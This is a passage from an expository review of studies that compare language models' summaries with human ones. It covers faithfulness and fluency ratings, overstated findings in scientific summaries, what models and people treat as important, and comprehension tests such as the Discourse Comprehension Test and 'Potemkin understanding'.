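Checking claim by claim gave a more mixed result. When both the document and the web counted as evidence, human summaries had a larger share of supported claims on average, by 4 to 13 percentage points. When only the document counted, people still led by about six points on four of the five kinds of material, but on science for the public the models scored between 72 and 75 per cent and the human writers 69. Liu and colleagues explain that people writing for the public add correct background that isn't in the paper.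 That is good practice for a journalist, but the document-only check is more relevant to whether a summariser grasped a particular document.

Better instructions narrowed the gap between people and the models but did not close it. On a subset of 120 documents, people's summaries beat the models' on informativeness 71 per cent of the time. This fell to 66 per cent when the models first listed the three to five most important claims and the evidence for them.

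The team also had each model write an abstract of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which no model could have seen in training. All five abstracts are fluent, but each contains at least one error. Readers without the paper could not tell that GPT had wrongly named Claude as the model closest to the human writers, when it was GPT, or that Claude had reported eight measures of language instead of seven.

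Liu and colleagues suggest that raters in earlier studies favoured the models' summaries because they gave an overall preference, which combines judgements of prose and content. That can't be the whole explanation, because the raters in Liu and colleagues' own study also gave an overall ranking, and they favoured the summaries written by people. Raters who have just scored faithfulness, with the source beside them, may give the prose less weight than raters who only have to say which summary they like.

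### Why smooth prose earns good marks

Liu and colleagues analysed the language of the summaries to find out what explained the coherence scores. The models used a less varied vocabulary, simpler sentence structures and fewer modifiers for each noun than the human writers did. They also wrote at greater length and kept closer to the order of the source, as in the copy-delete strategy that Brown and Day saw in younger pupils. Liu and colleagues think the simpler syntax and less varied vocabulary probably help raise the models' coherence scores. The evidence is correlational, because nobody rewrote the human summaries in simpler sentences to see whether their scores went up.

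The explanation fits what psychologists know about the fluency heuristic, the tendency to take ease of reading as a sign that something is true or good. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to see against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. In 2006 Daniel Oppenheimer replaced words in student essays with longer synonyms, and readers thought less of the writers even though the content had barely changed.

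*Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short model-written summaries of scientific papers varied widely in length and could be less readable than the abstracts they condensed.

An experiment with scientific abstracts shows how little readers can tell from the text alone. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning or a related field. The team took papers from before the release of ChatGPT and prepared three versions of each abstract: the original, one that the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the full paper, and the original as edited by the same model. About half the readers had to guess which version they were reading.

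Readers made 98 guesses about authorship and got 35 right, or 36 per cent; chance would give about 33 per cent. Of the 33 abstracts that the model had written from scratch, they identified three. One reader inferred comprehension from good prose and attributed one of the 33 to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding" of the problem.

Readers who knew how each abstract was produced gave the edited version the highest score for clarity, 1.38 on a scale from −2 to 2. The model's own abstracts scored 1.04 and the originals 0.98, but the differences were not statistically significant. When these readers chose a favourite, they strongly preferred the edited version.

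The three versions could differ in content as well as style, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the fluency heuristic. Readers also rated how trustworthy the abstracts were without the papers to compare them with, so their ratings can't show whether the trust was deserved.

### Overstated findings

A fluent summary can contain an error that few raters look for, which is a claim slightly broader than the evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this error in 4,900 summaries of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as general if it did any of the following:

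- described a whole category without a number or limit, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- put a result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

In one example, a trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omits the dose, the comparison and the time limit, and adds a claim about safety, yet it sounds like a fair paraphrase.

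For six of the ten models, summaries were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to contain general conclusions. The three Claude models showed no significant difference. Asking for accuracy made general conclusions more common overall, but not for every model. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a general conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
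|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The widely reported figure of 73 per cent is the difference between LLaMA's 93 and the original 20. It is not an error rate in the ordinary sense, because Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some general conclusions are justified and did not judge which ones were. Grawitch's critical reply, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, also stresses how specific their definition is. A change from "reduced" to "reduces" counts, whether or not the evidence would support it.

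Peters and Chin-Yee offer two explanations. The people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, so the models learn to write them. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies may also backfire, just as telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant can. They present the second idea as an untested analogy. The first is more plausible because training on preferences is known to reward whatever raters like, though the study did not test it either.

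The comparison with people used summaries of the same medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists write for other doctors. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained general conclusions. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. People often shorten this to "five times as likely", which overstates the difference. If half the specialists' summaries contained a general conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean 83 per cent of the models' summaries did.

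There appears to be no published replication on the models of 2026. The closest evidence is the science material in Liu and colleagues' study, where the models were instructed to preserve cautious wording and not to strengthen any claim. Raters still scored the human summaries higher for faithfulness, but that score covers every kind of error, so it cannot show whether this particular error has become rarer.

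### A year in a press office

For a year from around the end of 2023, Eisenstadt and her colleagues at the journal *Science* tested ChatGPT Plus by having it summarise about two papers a week that the team had already covered. They used three prompts, one of which followed the template for their press summaries. The writer who had covered each paper then judged the summaries.

Eisenstadt (2025) concluded in *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* that ChatGPT Plus did not meet the team's standards. She said in Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that the trial covered about 64 papers, and that the summaries averaged between two and three out of five for how compelling and how usable they were.

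She told Last Word on Nothing that her most worrying example came from a study that had found a correlation between childhood body mass index and schizophrenia. ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". When the team asked it for a single summary of two studies, it covered only one.

ChatGPT did better on review articles, in which a scientist has already explained what a body of research means. Eisenstadt says ChatGPT could "transcribe" such an explanation but could not produce one from a research paper.

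The trial has obvious weaknesses as an experiment. The judges knew which summaries were their own and had an interest in the outcome. Eisenstadt replies that only people who knew the papers could spot what was missing. That is true, but other people who had read the papers could have judged the summaries blind. The team also barely changed its simple prompts and used no models that write out step-by-step reasoning. The results show how ChatGPT did in 2024, and the causal headline is a good example of an error that a reader without the paper would miss.

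### Human error and falling error rates

A defender of the models can reply that people overstate findings too. According to Utrecht University, Chin-Yee says that human experts generalise too readily, for example from Western samples to everyone, and that models may have picked up the habit from their texts. Of the 200 abstracts in his study, 54 per cent already contained a general conclusion. The models might also have fared better in a comparison with press officers and marketing departments, who have reasons to exaggerate that the *Journal Watch* specialists lack.

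This weakens the case for treating overstatement as a sign that machines don't understand what they read. It does less to defend the summaries, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted what the models added to the source texts, with the scientists' own exaggerations already part of the baseline.

The other reply is that error rates have fallen. When Vectara launched its public leaderboard in 2023, the best model, GPT-4, added unsupported content to 3 per cent of its summaries. By August 2025, the leading models had rates of about 1 per cent or less (Vectara 2025). Vectara had changed its detection model in the meantime, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is probably real.

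Vectara has since introduced a harder set of documents, which it keeps private. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 10.4 per cent on the new set and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 10.6 per cent. Because the documents are different, the higher rates don't show that models have got worse. The rate of 1 per cent comes from the older, easier test, and a user with a long technical report should expect more errors than that.

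Human checks also find few outright inventions. For *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists checked 223 model-written statements about the contributions of 50 research papers against the papers themselves. They judged 91.7 per cent fully supported, about 8 per cent partially supported and none unsupported. A statement that made a finding a little too broad could easily be rated partially supported.

### What a high rating supports

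How strongly a high rating supports the claim that a chatbot reads intuitively depends on who gave the rating and what they had read. High ratings from readers who saw only the summary are evidence that it is fluent. If the readers also read the document carefully, their ratings can show that the summary is faithful and that it includes the right points by their standards. On the evidence from spring 2026, the best models do well on fluency, faithfulness and selection, but careful human writers still do better on the last two.

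Even a perfect score would not show how the summariser produced the summary, as with the pupils who copied and deleted. Treating the score as a measure of comprehension raises a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

Low marks are just as hard to interpret. The writers at *Science* objected that ChatGPT overused the word "groundbreaking", but someone who understood a paper perfectly might do the same. Liu and colleagues' raters may have marked a summary down because it included different information than they would have, even if the model had understood every line.

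## How models choose what to include, compared with people

Ratings of summaries reflect accuracy and prose as well as the choice of content. Researchers can study that choice more directly by comparing the points a model includes in its summaries with the points people choose.

People disagree about what to include in a summary, so their choices are a loose standard for judging models. In *Not Worth Mentioning?*, Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026) used 32 English documents of 16 kinds, including news stories, conversations and court transcripts. Each document had summaries by five people, and the researchers recorded which of the documents' roughly 3,800 clauses contributed to each summary. Of the clauses that contributed to any summary, the largest group contributed to only one of the five. The writers had all followed guidelines that told them to stay close to the text, and they might have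 differed more without those guidelines.

No simple rule explained which clauses people included in their summaries. People favoured clauses that came early, were long or were central to the document's structure, but a statistical model that used such features sorted only 73.9 per cent of clauses correctly, compared with 72.3 per cent for always answering "not included". A chatbot that leaves out a point that one person included may therefore be no further from human judgement than a second person would be.

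### Shrinking the summary

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) inferred what models treat as important from what they keep when space is limited. Importance inferred this way is observed salience. Stated salience is the importance a person or model gives something when asked directly.

The method has four steps:

1. Each model summarises a document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length.
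2. GPT-4o reads a sample of the summaries and proposes questions that they answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" The researchers merge questions that ask for the same thing.
3. A language model answers each question from the full document and splits the answer into single claims.
4. Another program checks which of these claims each summary supports.

The answerability of a question t from a summary s is the share of the claims in the full answer that the summary supports:

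f(t, s) = (1 / |Aₜ|) × Σₐ e(a, s)

where Aₜ is the set of claims in the full answer, |Aₜ| is their number, and e(a, s) is 1 if the summary supports claim a and 0 if it does not. Averaging this over all the documents that answer the question gives the question's score at each length. Questions that stay answerable in very short summaries count as more salient.

Suppose a report describes a trial of a drug against stroke, and the question is what the trial found. The full answer contains four claims. A ten-word summary such as "Drug lowers stroke risk in older patients, a trial finds" supports only one of them. Longer summaries might do better, as in this invented example:

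| Claim in the full answer | 10 words | 20 words | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered the risk of stroke | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The risk fell by half | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The comparison was with a placebo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patients took the drug for two years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Answerability** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The question of how the researchers recruited the patients would count as less salient than the question about the findings if it scored 0 until the summary reached 100 words. However, the measure is biased toward questions with short answers, because a short summary can cover an answer that consists of one claim but has no room for one that consists of thirty, however important the question is.

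Trienes and colleagues tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all 13. The documents were 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 "related work" sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. People rarely publish summaries of such texts, so the models' training data probably contained few examples to imitate.

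### Consistent choices

The models prioritised information sensibly. For clinical trials, the focus of the study and the condition under treatment appeared even in ten-word summaries, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26 per cent of the abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently, so the models were doing more than repeating the most common topics in such abstracts.

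The order of the questions by observed salience was also very stable across repeated runs of the same model. The average Spearman's correlation between runs was 0.98, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because one of the study's baselines, a program that picked text from the document at random, produced rankings that correlated at 0.92 from run to run. This is probably because some answers recur throughout a document while others appear in only one sentence, so random extracts answer the same questions best each time. Averaging over a hundred or more documents then removes most of the remaining variation.

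Individual claims provide better evidence of consistency. Trienes and colleagues measured how consistently two runs of a model included the same claims from the same document, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other documents. Models from different developers often agreed about as well as models from the same family, so whatever guides their choices is largely shared.

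### What models keep and what they say matters

The researchers also asked each model to rate the importance of every question from 1 to 5. They did this five times, with the questions in a different order each time. These ratings were much less stable than the summaries. Repeated ratings correlated at 0.45 on average, ranging from 0.20 for OLMo, a small open model, to 0.76 for GPT-4o.

Stated and observed salience matched only weakly. The correlation averaged 0.33 across models, and the best result was 0.56, for GPT-4o mini. Ratings that change from one run to the next cannot match anything closely, so part of the gap is noise. But GPT-4o's ratings were fairly consistent and still correlated at only 0.50 with what its summaries kept. (Tacit knowledge would produce such a gap, but the gap alone does not prove it.)

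### The experts' ratings

Eighteen experts rated the same questions. Three physicians rated those for the clinical trials, and five people with relevant training rated those for each of the other kinds of document. The table shows four average correlations. "Random extracts" refers to the program that picks text at random.

| Documents | Experts with one another | Models' summaries with experts | Random extracts with experts | Models' ratings with experts |
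|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Computational linguistics | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

On average, the content the models kept matched the experts' ratings hardly better than random extracts did. Trienes and colleagues conclude that the information models prioritise aligns only weakly with what people consider important.

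However, the averages obscure large differences between fields. The astrophysicists barely agreed with one another, so no summariser could have agreed closely with all of them. The trial abstracts were only about 290 words long, and the comparison used the 200-word summaries because that length matched the experts best overall. Even a random extract of that length keeps about two-thirds of the abstract, so the models had little to decide about what to include. But shorter summaries of trials matched the physicians no better, so length alone does not explain the models' poor result there.

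The meetings are the most informative case. A 200-word summary of a transcript averaging almost 11,000 words has to leave out nearly everything, and the experts agreed fairly well about what mattered. The study gives separate meeting results for four models, whose summaries correlated with the experts' ratings at between 0.51 and 0.59. That is close to the experts' agreement with one another and far above the random extracts. The average across all the systems was much lower, at 0.31, so those without separate results must have pulled it down. With ten questions and five raters, the figures are imprecise, but they don't support the view that models in general have a poor sense of what matters in a meeting.

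The next table shows some revealing disagreements. It puts what the models kept on the same 1 to 5 scale as the ratings.

| Question | What models kept | What models said | What experts said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: main outcome | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: significant statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Astrophysics: limitations of the study | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

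The physicians wanted the statistics, and one thought readers should work out the implications for themselves. The models' summaries favoured the implications instead. This fits Peters and Chin-Yee's findings on overstatement, since a summary that drops the numbers and keeps the recommendations tends to sound more general than the trial's results.

The experts wrote no summaries. They rated each question for a whole type of document, with one example answer to guide them. The study thus compares what models do with what people say, and what Brown and Day's writing teachers said was a poor guide to what they did. A fairer comparison would have had the experts summarise the same documents within the same word limits.

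### Asking newer models directly

In more recent studies, researchers have asked models which parts of a text are important and compared the answers with people's choices. In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 the 32 documents that Zeldes and colleagues had used, and asked them to list the most important clauses without seeing any summaries. They counted a clause as correct if at least one of the five human summaries had drawn on it.

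On a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly chosen clauses, GPT scored 0.26 and Claude 0.43. Those scores are poor, but 74 per cent of the clauses GPT picked were correct. It scored low because it found only 16 per cent of the correct clauses, and the researchers had not explained in the instructions how broadly they defined importance. After seeing one worked example, both models scored about 0.5.

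The corresponding human score of 0.70 came from two people who were given the summaries and only had to match them to the text, so it doesn't measure how well a person would do at the models' task. The team also switched off step-by-step reasoning to save money, so the models might have done better under normal conditions.

Models and people can be compared more cleanly on a simpler task, such as picking the most important sentence in a short story. Sterner, Lascarides and Keller (2026) had people do this for 500 five-sentence stories in *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience*. In one story, Ricky is playing tennis with Bob when Bob's serve hits him on the head. Ricky faints, Bob gives him water, and Ricky recovers. The serve is the key event because nothing after it makes sense without it.

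Five people judged each story, and another five judged 50 of the stories. The two groups' rankings correlated at 0.50. GPT-4.1 followed the same instructions, and its rankings correlated with people's at 0.53, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. Always ranking later sentences as more important gave a correlation of only 0.29.

GPT-4.1 was good at finding the sentence people chose most often, but its choices varied less than theirs. Five people typically split their choices between about two sentences, while the model, asked ten times, nearly always chose the same one.

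Longer texts left more room for error. People had marked the turning points in plot summaries of 99 films. On average, GPT-5 rated these turning points higher than 76 per cent of the surrounding sentences, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4.1 did equally well.

In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used highlights that people had made for their own purposes. They collected 120 web pages, each highlighted by at least twelve readers, and took the sentences with the most highlights as the crowd's choice. They then asked models to rank the sentences by importance and kept the top fifth.

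Readers highlight long sentences and early sentences more often, so a model could do well by favouring either. To rule this out, the researchers compared each popular sentence with unhighlighted sentences of similar length and position on the same page. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4 per cent of the popular sentences and 19.9 per cent of the matched sentences. A program that kept only the opening of the page showed almost no preference for the popular sentences, as expected if the matching works.

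The table shows how much more often each method kept a popular sentence than its counterparts, in percentage points averaged over the pages.

| Method | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.6 |
| A single human reader | 18.2 |
| Best word-counting method | 9.8 |
| Opening of the page | 0.3 |

GPT-5.4 agreed with the crowd about as well as an individual reader did. The best word-counting method, which favours sentences that share vocabulary with the rest of the page, much as TextRank does, agreed with the crowd half as much. When the researchers also matched sentences on shared vocabulary, GPT-5.4's advantage shrank by only about one point. Its choices must have depended on something besides position, length and repeated words, though that could include other surface cues.

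Both researchers work for Glasp, the company whose highlighting service supplied the data. Highlights record what readers wanted to keep, which might be a memorable line rather than a main point. Changing the wording of the request could also halve or double the models' advantage.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe acknowledge that their result appears to contradict the weak agreement that Trienes and colleagues found. They note that the two studies used different kinds of human judgement, that ranking differs from summarising, and that the earlier study did not correct for position and length, but they leave the conflict unresolved.

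The difference between ranking and summarising probably explains part of it. All three newer studies test stated salience. Even in the older study, GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the experts' than its summaries were (0.49 against 0.24, averaged over the three kinds of document with both figures). Models may be better at identifying what people consider important than at giving it space when they write. If so, asking for the main points before the summary should help, and it did help a little in Liu and colleagues' study.

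### Scientists' one-sentence summaries

*Not too long do read*, by Zhuoqi Lyu and Qing Ke, compares models' summaries with those written by researchers. In scientific review articles, researchers sometimes add a sentence to an entry in the reference list to explain what the cited paper contributed. Lyu and Ke collected 35,626 of these notes, mostly on biology and medicine, and paired them with the abstracts of the cited papers. Five open models then summarised the abstracts, with the length of each researcher's note as a guide.

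Some papers had notes from more than one researcher, so Lyu and Ke measured how closely those notes resembled each other and used the result as a human baseline.

| Measure of similarity to a researcher's note | Best model | Another researcher |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.263 | 0.273 |
| METEOR (shared words, allowing for variants) | 0.249 | 0.216 |
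| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| MoverScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.566 | 0.564 |

People score higher than models on exact wording, but the best models match or beat people on the other measures. Lyu and Ke infer that some models identify the important information as well as experts do.

DeepSeek-R1's lead on METEOR is weak evidence. METEOR scores depend mostly on how many of the reference's words a summary covers, which favours longer summaries, and DeepSeek-R1's averaged 60 words against 25 for the researchers. Gemma 3 is a better test because its summaries averaged 29 words. It has the best model score on every other measure and nearly matches the human baseline on both measures of meaning.

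Even so, the researchers' notes have so few words in common that a model's summary can resemble one note as closely as another researcher's does without being very similar to it. Two summaries of the same abstract will also score well on similarity of meaning just because they are about the same thing. The researchers may have read the full papers, and they were writing for their own reviews, so they had reasons for their choices that a model could not get from the abstract alone.

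A separate analysis more directly supports the claim that people and models make similar choices. Lyu and Ke traced the words of each summary to the part of the abstract they probably came from. Both people and models took the most words from the results and the fewest from the statement of objectives. However, the models copied more. About 46 per cent of the words in the researchers' notes did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33 to 40 per cent for the models.

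Abstracts are also an easy test of selection, because their authors have already done most of the selecting and usually state the main finding. The Pellow ferry passage is shorter than many abstracts but would be a harder test, because it never states its main point.

### Which parts of a novel get in

Summarising a novel requires much more selection. Hicke and colleagues compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models. Each model summarised every novel four times, twice from the full text and twice from only the title and author. In each pair, one request included Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries.

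The team then had a language model, GPT-OSS 120b, match every summary sentence to the chapters it described. Writers presumably gave more sentences to the chapters they considered more important. The table shows the position of the matched chapters, from 0 (the start of the novel) to 1 (the end). The figures for individual models average all four requests, and the last two rows average all nine models without the guidelines.

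| Source of the summaries | Chapters skipped | Sentences matching no chapter | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 22% | 9% | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17% | 6% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9b), a small open model | 45% | 27% | 0.54 |
| All models, full text | 27% | 5% | 0.57 |
| All models, title and author only | 42% | 23% | 0.53 |

The strongest models skipped about as many chapters as people did. GPT 5.4 skipped fewer, but its summaries were longer, averaging 49 sentences against Wikipedia's 38 or 39, so it had more room to mention everything.

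The more interesting difference is that the models' summaries favour endings more than people's do. Wikipedia's summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, while GPT 5.4's coverage rose sharply in the last part. The average position in the book differs only slightly, at 0.54 for people and 0.57 for models, which is about one chapter in a novel of average length (32 chapters). Moving one match in fifteen from the average human position to the very end of the book would produce the whole gap (0.03 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 1/15). The tilt was also stronger in larger models, so it isn't simply a weakness of the small ones.

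Whether the tilt is a mistake depends on the standard used. Several editors may write and revise a Wikipedia plot summary, and they follow shared conventions about what it should cover, so it is a sound reference text but not a record of what one reader intuitively found important. Individual readers may care more about endings. In Sterner and colleagues' short stories, for example, people's choices also leaned towards later sentences.

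Other readers have objected to the tilt, however. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, collected readers' comments on models' summaries of whole books. Readers criticised at least 20 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's summaries for overemphasising the ending, compared with 7.7 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's.

On other material, models have favoured the beginning instead. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries of product reviews and news interviews were slightly more similar to the beginning of the source than to its middle or end. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people who worked on an early book-summarising system reported that it also focused more on earlier material. Favouring the beginning can be a shortcut, but it can also be good judgement, since Zeldes and colleagues found that people's summaries favour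 earlier clauses too.

Matching sentences to chapters adds some uncertainty. GPT-OSS, which did the matching, scored 80 out of 100 when compared with two people's decisions on four novels. Most of its errors should affect human and model summaries alike and so partly cancel out, but they may not cancel completely because the models tended to write broader sentences. A sentence by GPT 5.4 matched 2.7 chapters on average, compared with 2.0 for a Wikipedia sentence, which gave GPT-OSS more chances to make mistakes on GPT 5.4's summaries. Such errors could easily matter when the difference in position is only 0.03.

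### Closer to people without the book

The average position of the models' matches was 0.53 when they had only the title and author, and 0.57 when they had the full text. Wikipedia's average was 0.54, so on this measure, giving the models the full text made their summaries less like human ones.

One possible explanation is that a model without the text draws on what people have written about the book, and so reproduces their emphasis. Another is that summaries from memory are vaguer and contain more mistakes. Almost a quarter of their sentences matched no chapter, and matches scattered at random would pull the average towards the middle of the book. Hicke and colleagues' data do not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a human-like distribution of emphasis can arise without the model reading the novel.

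The models did make use of the text when they had it. Besides skipping fewer chapters, they followed the order of the story more closely. On a scale where 1 means that a summary keeps exactly to the order of the chapters, Wikipedia's summaries scored 0.70, the models' scored 0.62 with the full text, and their summaries from the title and author scored 0.50. (Liu and colleagues found that models kept to the source's order more closely than people did, but they used different texts and a different measure.)

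### Attention inside one model

Hicke and colleagues also examined the attention of one of the models, Qwen 3.5 (9b), while it summarised four novels from the full text. For each sentence of a summary, they calculated the share of attention given to each chapter, averaged over eight of the model's layers. If the model draws on the text in an orderly way, it should attend a good deal to chapter 12 when it writes a sentence about chapter 12.

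To some extent it did. Attention to a chapter correlated at 0.32 with whether the sentence described it, and the chapter with the most attention was one that the sentence described 63 per cent of the time. The results varied widely between novels:

| Novel | Chapters | Top chapter correct, plain request | Top chapter correct, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carmilla* | 17 | 86% | 95% |
| *Kazan* | 27 | 75% | 79% |
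| *Kim* | 15 | 41% | 70% |
| *Rookwood* | 51 | 25% | 33% |

Even the figures for *Rookwood* are well above chance. If a sentence describes two or three of the 51 chapters, a chapter picked at random would be correct about 5 per cent of the time. Hicke and colleagues suggest that the model has more trouble directing its attention in longer books, and that this may contribute to worse summaries. The guidelines improved the results even though they contain nothing about the plot, apparently by helping the model to find the relevant passages.

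The evidence comes from a small model and only four novels, so the pattern may not hold for the leading chatbots. Attention is also an imperfect record of where information comes from. As a network processes a book, it can carry information from an early chapter into its encoding of later words and retrieve it from there. A sentence about chapter 3 might therefore draw on chapter 3 even when most of the attention goes elsewhere.

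The measurements also show only which chapters the model drew on once it was writing about a particular event, not why it chose that event over the hundreds it left out. To find that out, researchers would need to identify what inside the model represents importance, change it, and see whether the summary changes too.

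## Testing comprehension beyond the summary

A person who has understood a story can answer questions that their summary doesn't cover, including questions about things the story only implies. Copying out a few sentences or remembering another reader's summary often isn't enough to answer such questions, so asking them is an obvious way to find out whether a chatbot understood what it summarised.

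### Questions about eleven short stories

In *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024) gave GPT-4 the Discourse Comprehension Test, a medical test of how well people with brain damage follow a story. It contains 12 mildly funny stories of about 200 words, each with eight questions. GPT-4 had probably not seen most of them in training, because the profession keeps the test out of public view. The team dropped one story whose questions had a different format, leaving 11 stories and 88 yes-or-no questions.

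In one story, a man at a garage sale asks for a lumpy old mattress that the organisers are about to throw away. He explains that his father-in-law is coming to stay and he doesn't want him to get too comfortable. The questions cover both main ideas and details, some stated in the story and others only implied.

| Type of question | Example | Definite correct answers from GPT-4, all stories |
|---|---|---|
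| Stated main idea | Was the mattress in terrible condition? | 22 of 22 |
| Implied main idea | Was the man fond of his father-in-law? | 21 of 22 |
| Stated detail | Did the women put up a sign at a shopping centre? | 22 of 22 |
| Implied detail | Was it cold on the day of the sale? | 17 of 22 |

GPT-4 gave no wrong answers, but six times it hedged by replying that the story did not say. Shultz and colleagues gave half a mark for each of these replies, for a score of 96.6 per cent. In an earlier study, 40 adults without brain damage had scored 93.1 per cent. With no marks for hedging, GPT-4's score drops to 93.2 per cent. Neither score differs significantly from the human one.

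How hedges are scored matters more for the implied answers, where all six occurred. GPT-4 scores 93.2 per cent on these if hedges get half marks and 86.4 per cent if they get none, compared with 90.5 per cent for people. Hedging is sensible when a text leaves something open, but the people in the earlier study always answered yes or no.

A correct yes or no answer can also hide a missed inference. GPT-4 answered that it was not cold on the day of the garage sale, but added that the story gave no information about the temperature, even though the women make iced tea and sit in the shade.

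The test was a poor choice for comparing GPT-4 with a good reader. The stories suit children of ten to twelve, and healthy adults get nearly everything right, so there is little room for anyone to do better. With only 88 answers, a gap of five points in either direction could be due to chance. Also, the people heard each story and had five seconds to answer each question from memory, while GPT-4 had the text in its input.

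Shultz and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to summarise the stories. Its summaries were accurate but contained few inferences. When the request mentioned ideas that the reader must infer, GPT-4 supplied 54 of them, or about five per story. A plain summary can therefore understate what a model can infer. But some of the 54 were stock remarks, such as that the women's pricing of the goods showed dedication and hard work. Nobody gave people the same request, so we can't tell whether 54 is a lot.

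The team also tested GPT-4 on harder material, using 14 questions from a practice paper for the American law school admission test. One passage is an argument that the high price of a rare tulip bulb in seventeenth-century Holland was rational, because its owner could grow and sell many cheap descendants. Test-takers must then choose the best analogy to someone who buys a bulb at a high price and later sells one of the same variety for much less. GPT-4 chose a publisher who pays a fortune for a novel and sells affordable copies, and rejected an art dealer who sells a painting at a loss. Matching words would not lead to that answer. GPT-4 got all 14 questions right, but the practice paper was available online with explanations of the answers, so these may have been in its training data.

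### Why a test for people may not work for models

Shultz and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 genuinely understands what it reads. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) question this kind of inference. They argue that examiners can test people with a handful of questions because people misunderstand things in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

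They put the argument in mathematical form. An interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold:

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

By definition, a person who answers the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept. But a model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would. It could then answer the keystone questions correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

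The argument applies to summaries, which teachers tend to treat as a sign of wider comprehension. For models, researchers have to check whether those that summarise well also show other signs of comprehension.

Mancoridis and colleagues first tested understanding by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply each correctly defined concept by classifying examples, writing their own, and editing examples to fit or break the definition. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that it did not rhyme.

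The table shows the failure rates of three models. The last column, incoherence, measures how often a model's label for its own example contradicted what it had set out to write. In the columns for classifying and incoherence, a score of 1 is no better than guessing, so a classification score of 0.55 means about 28 per cent of answers were wrong.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Incoherence |
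|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
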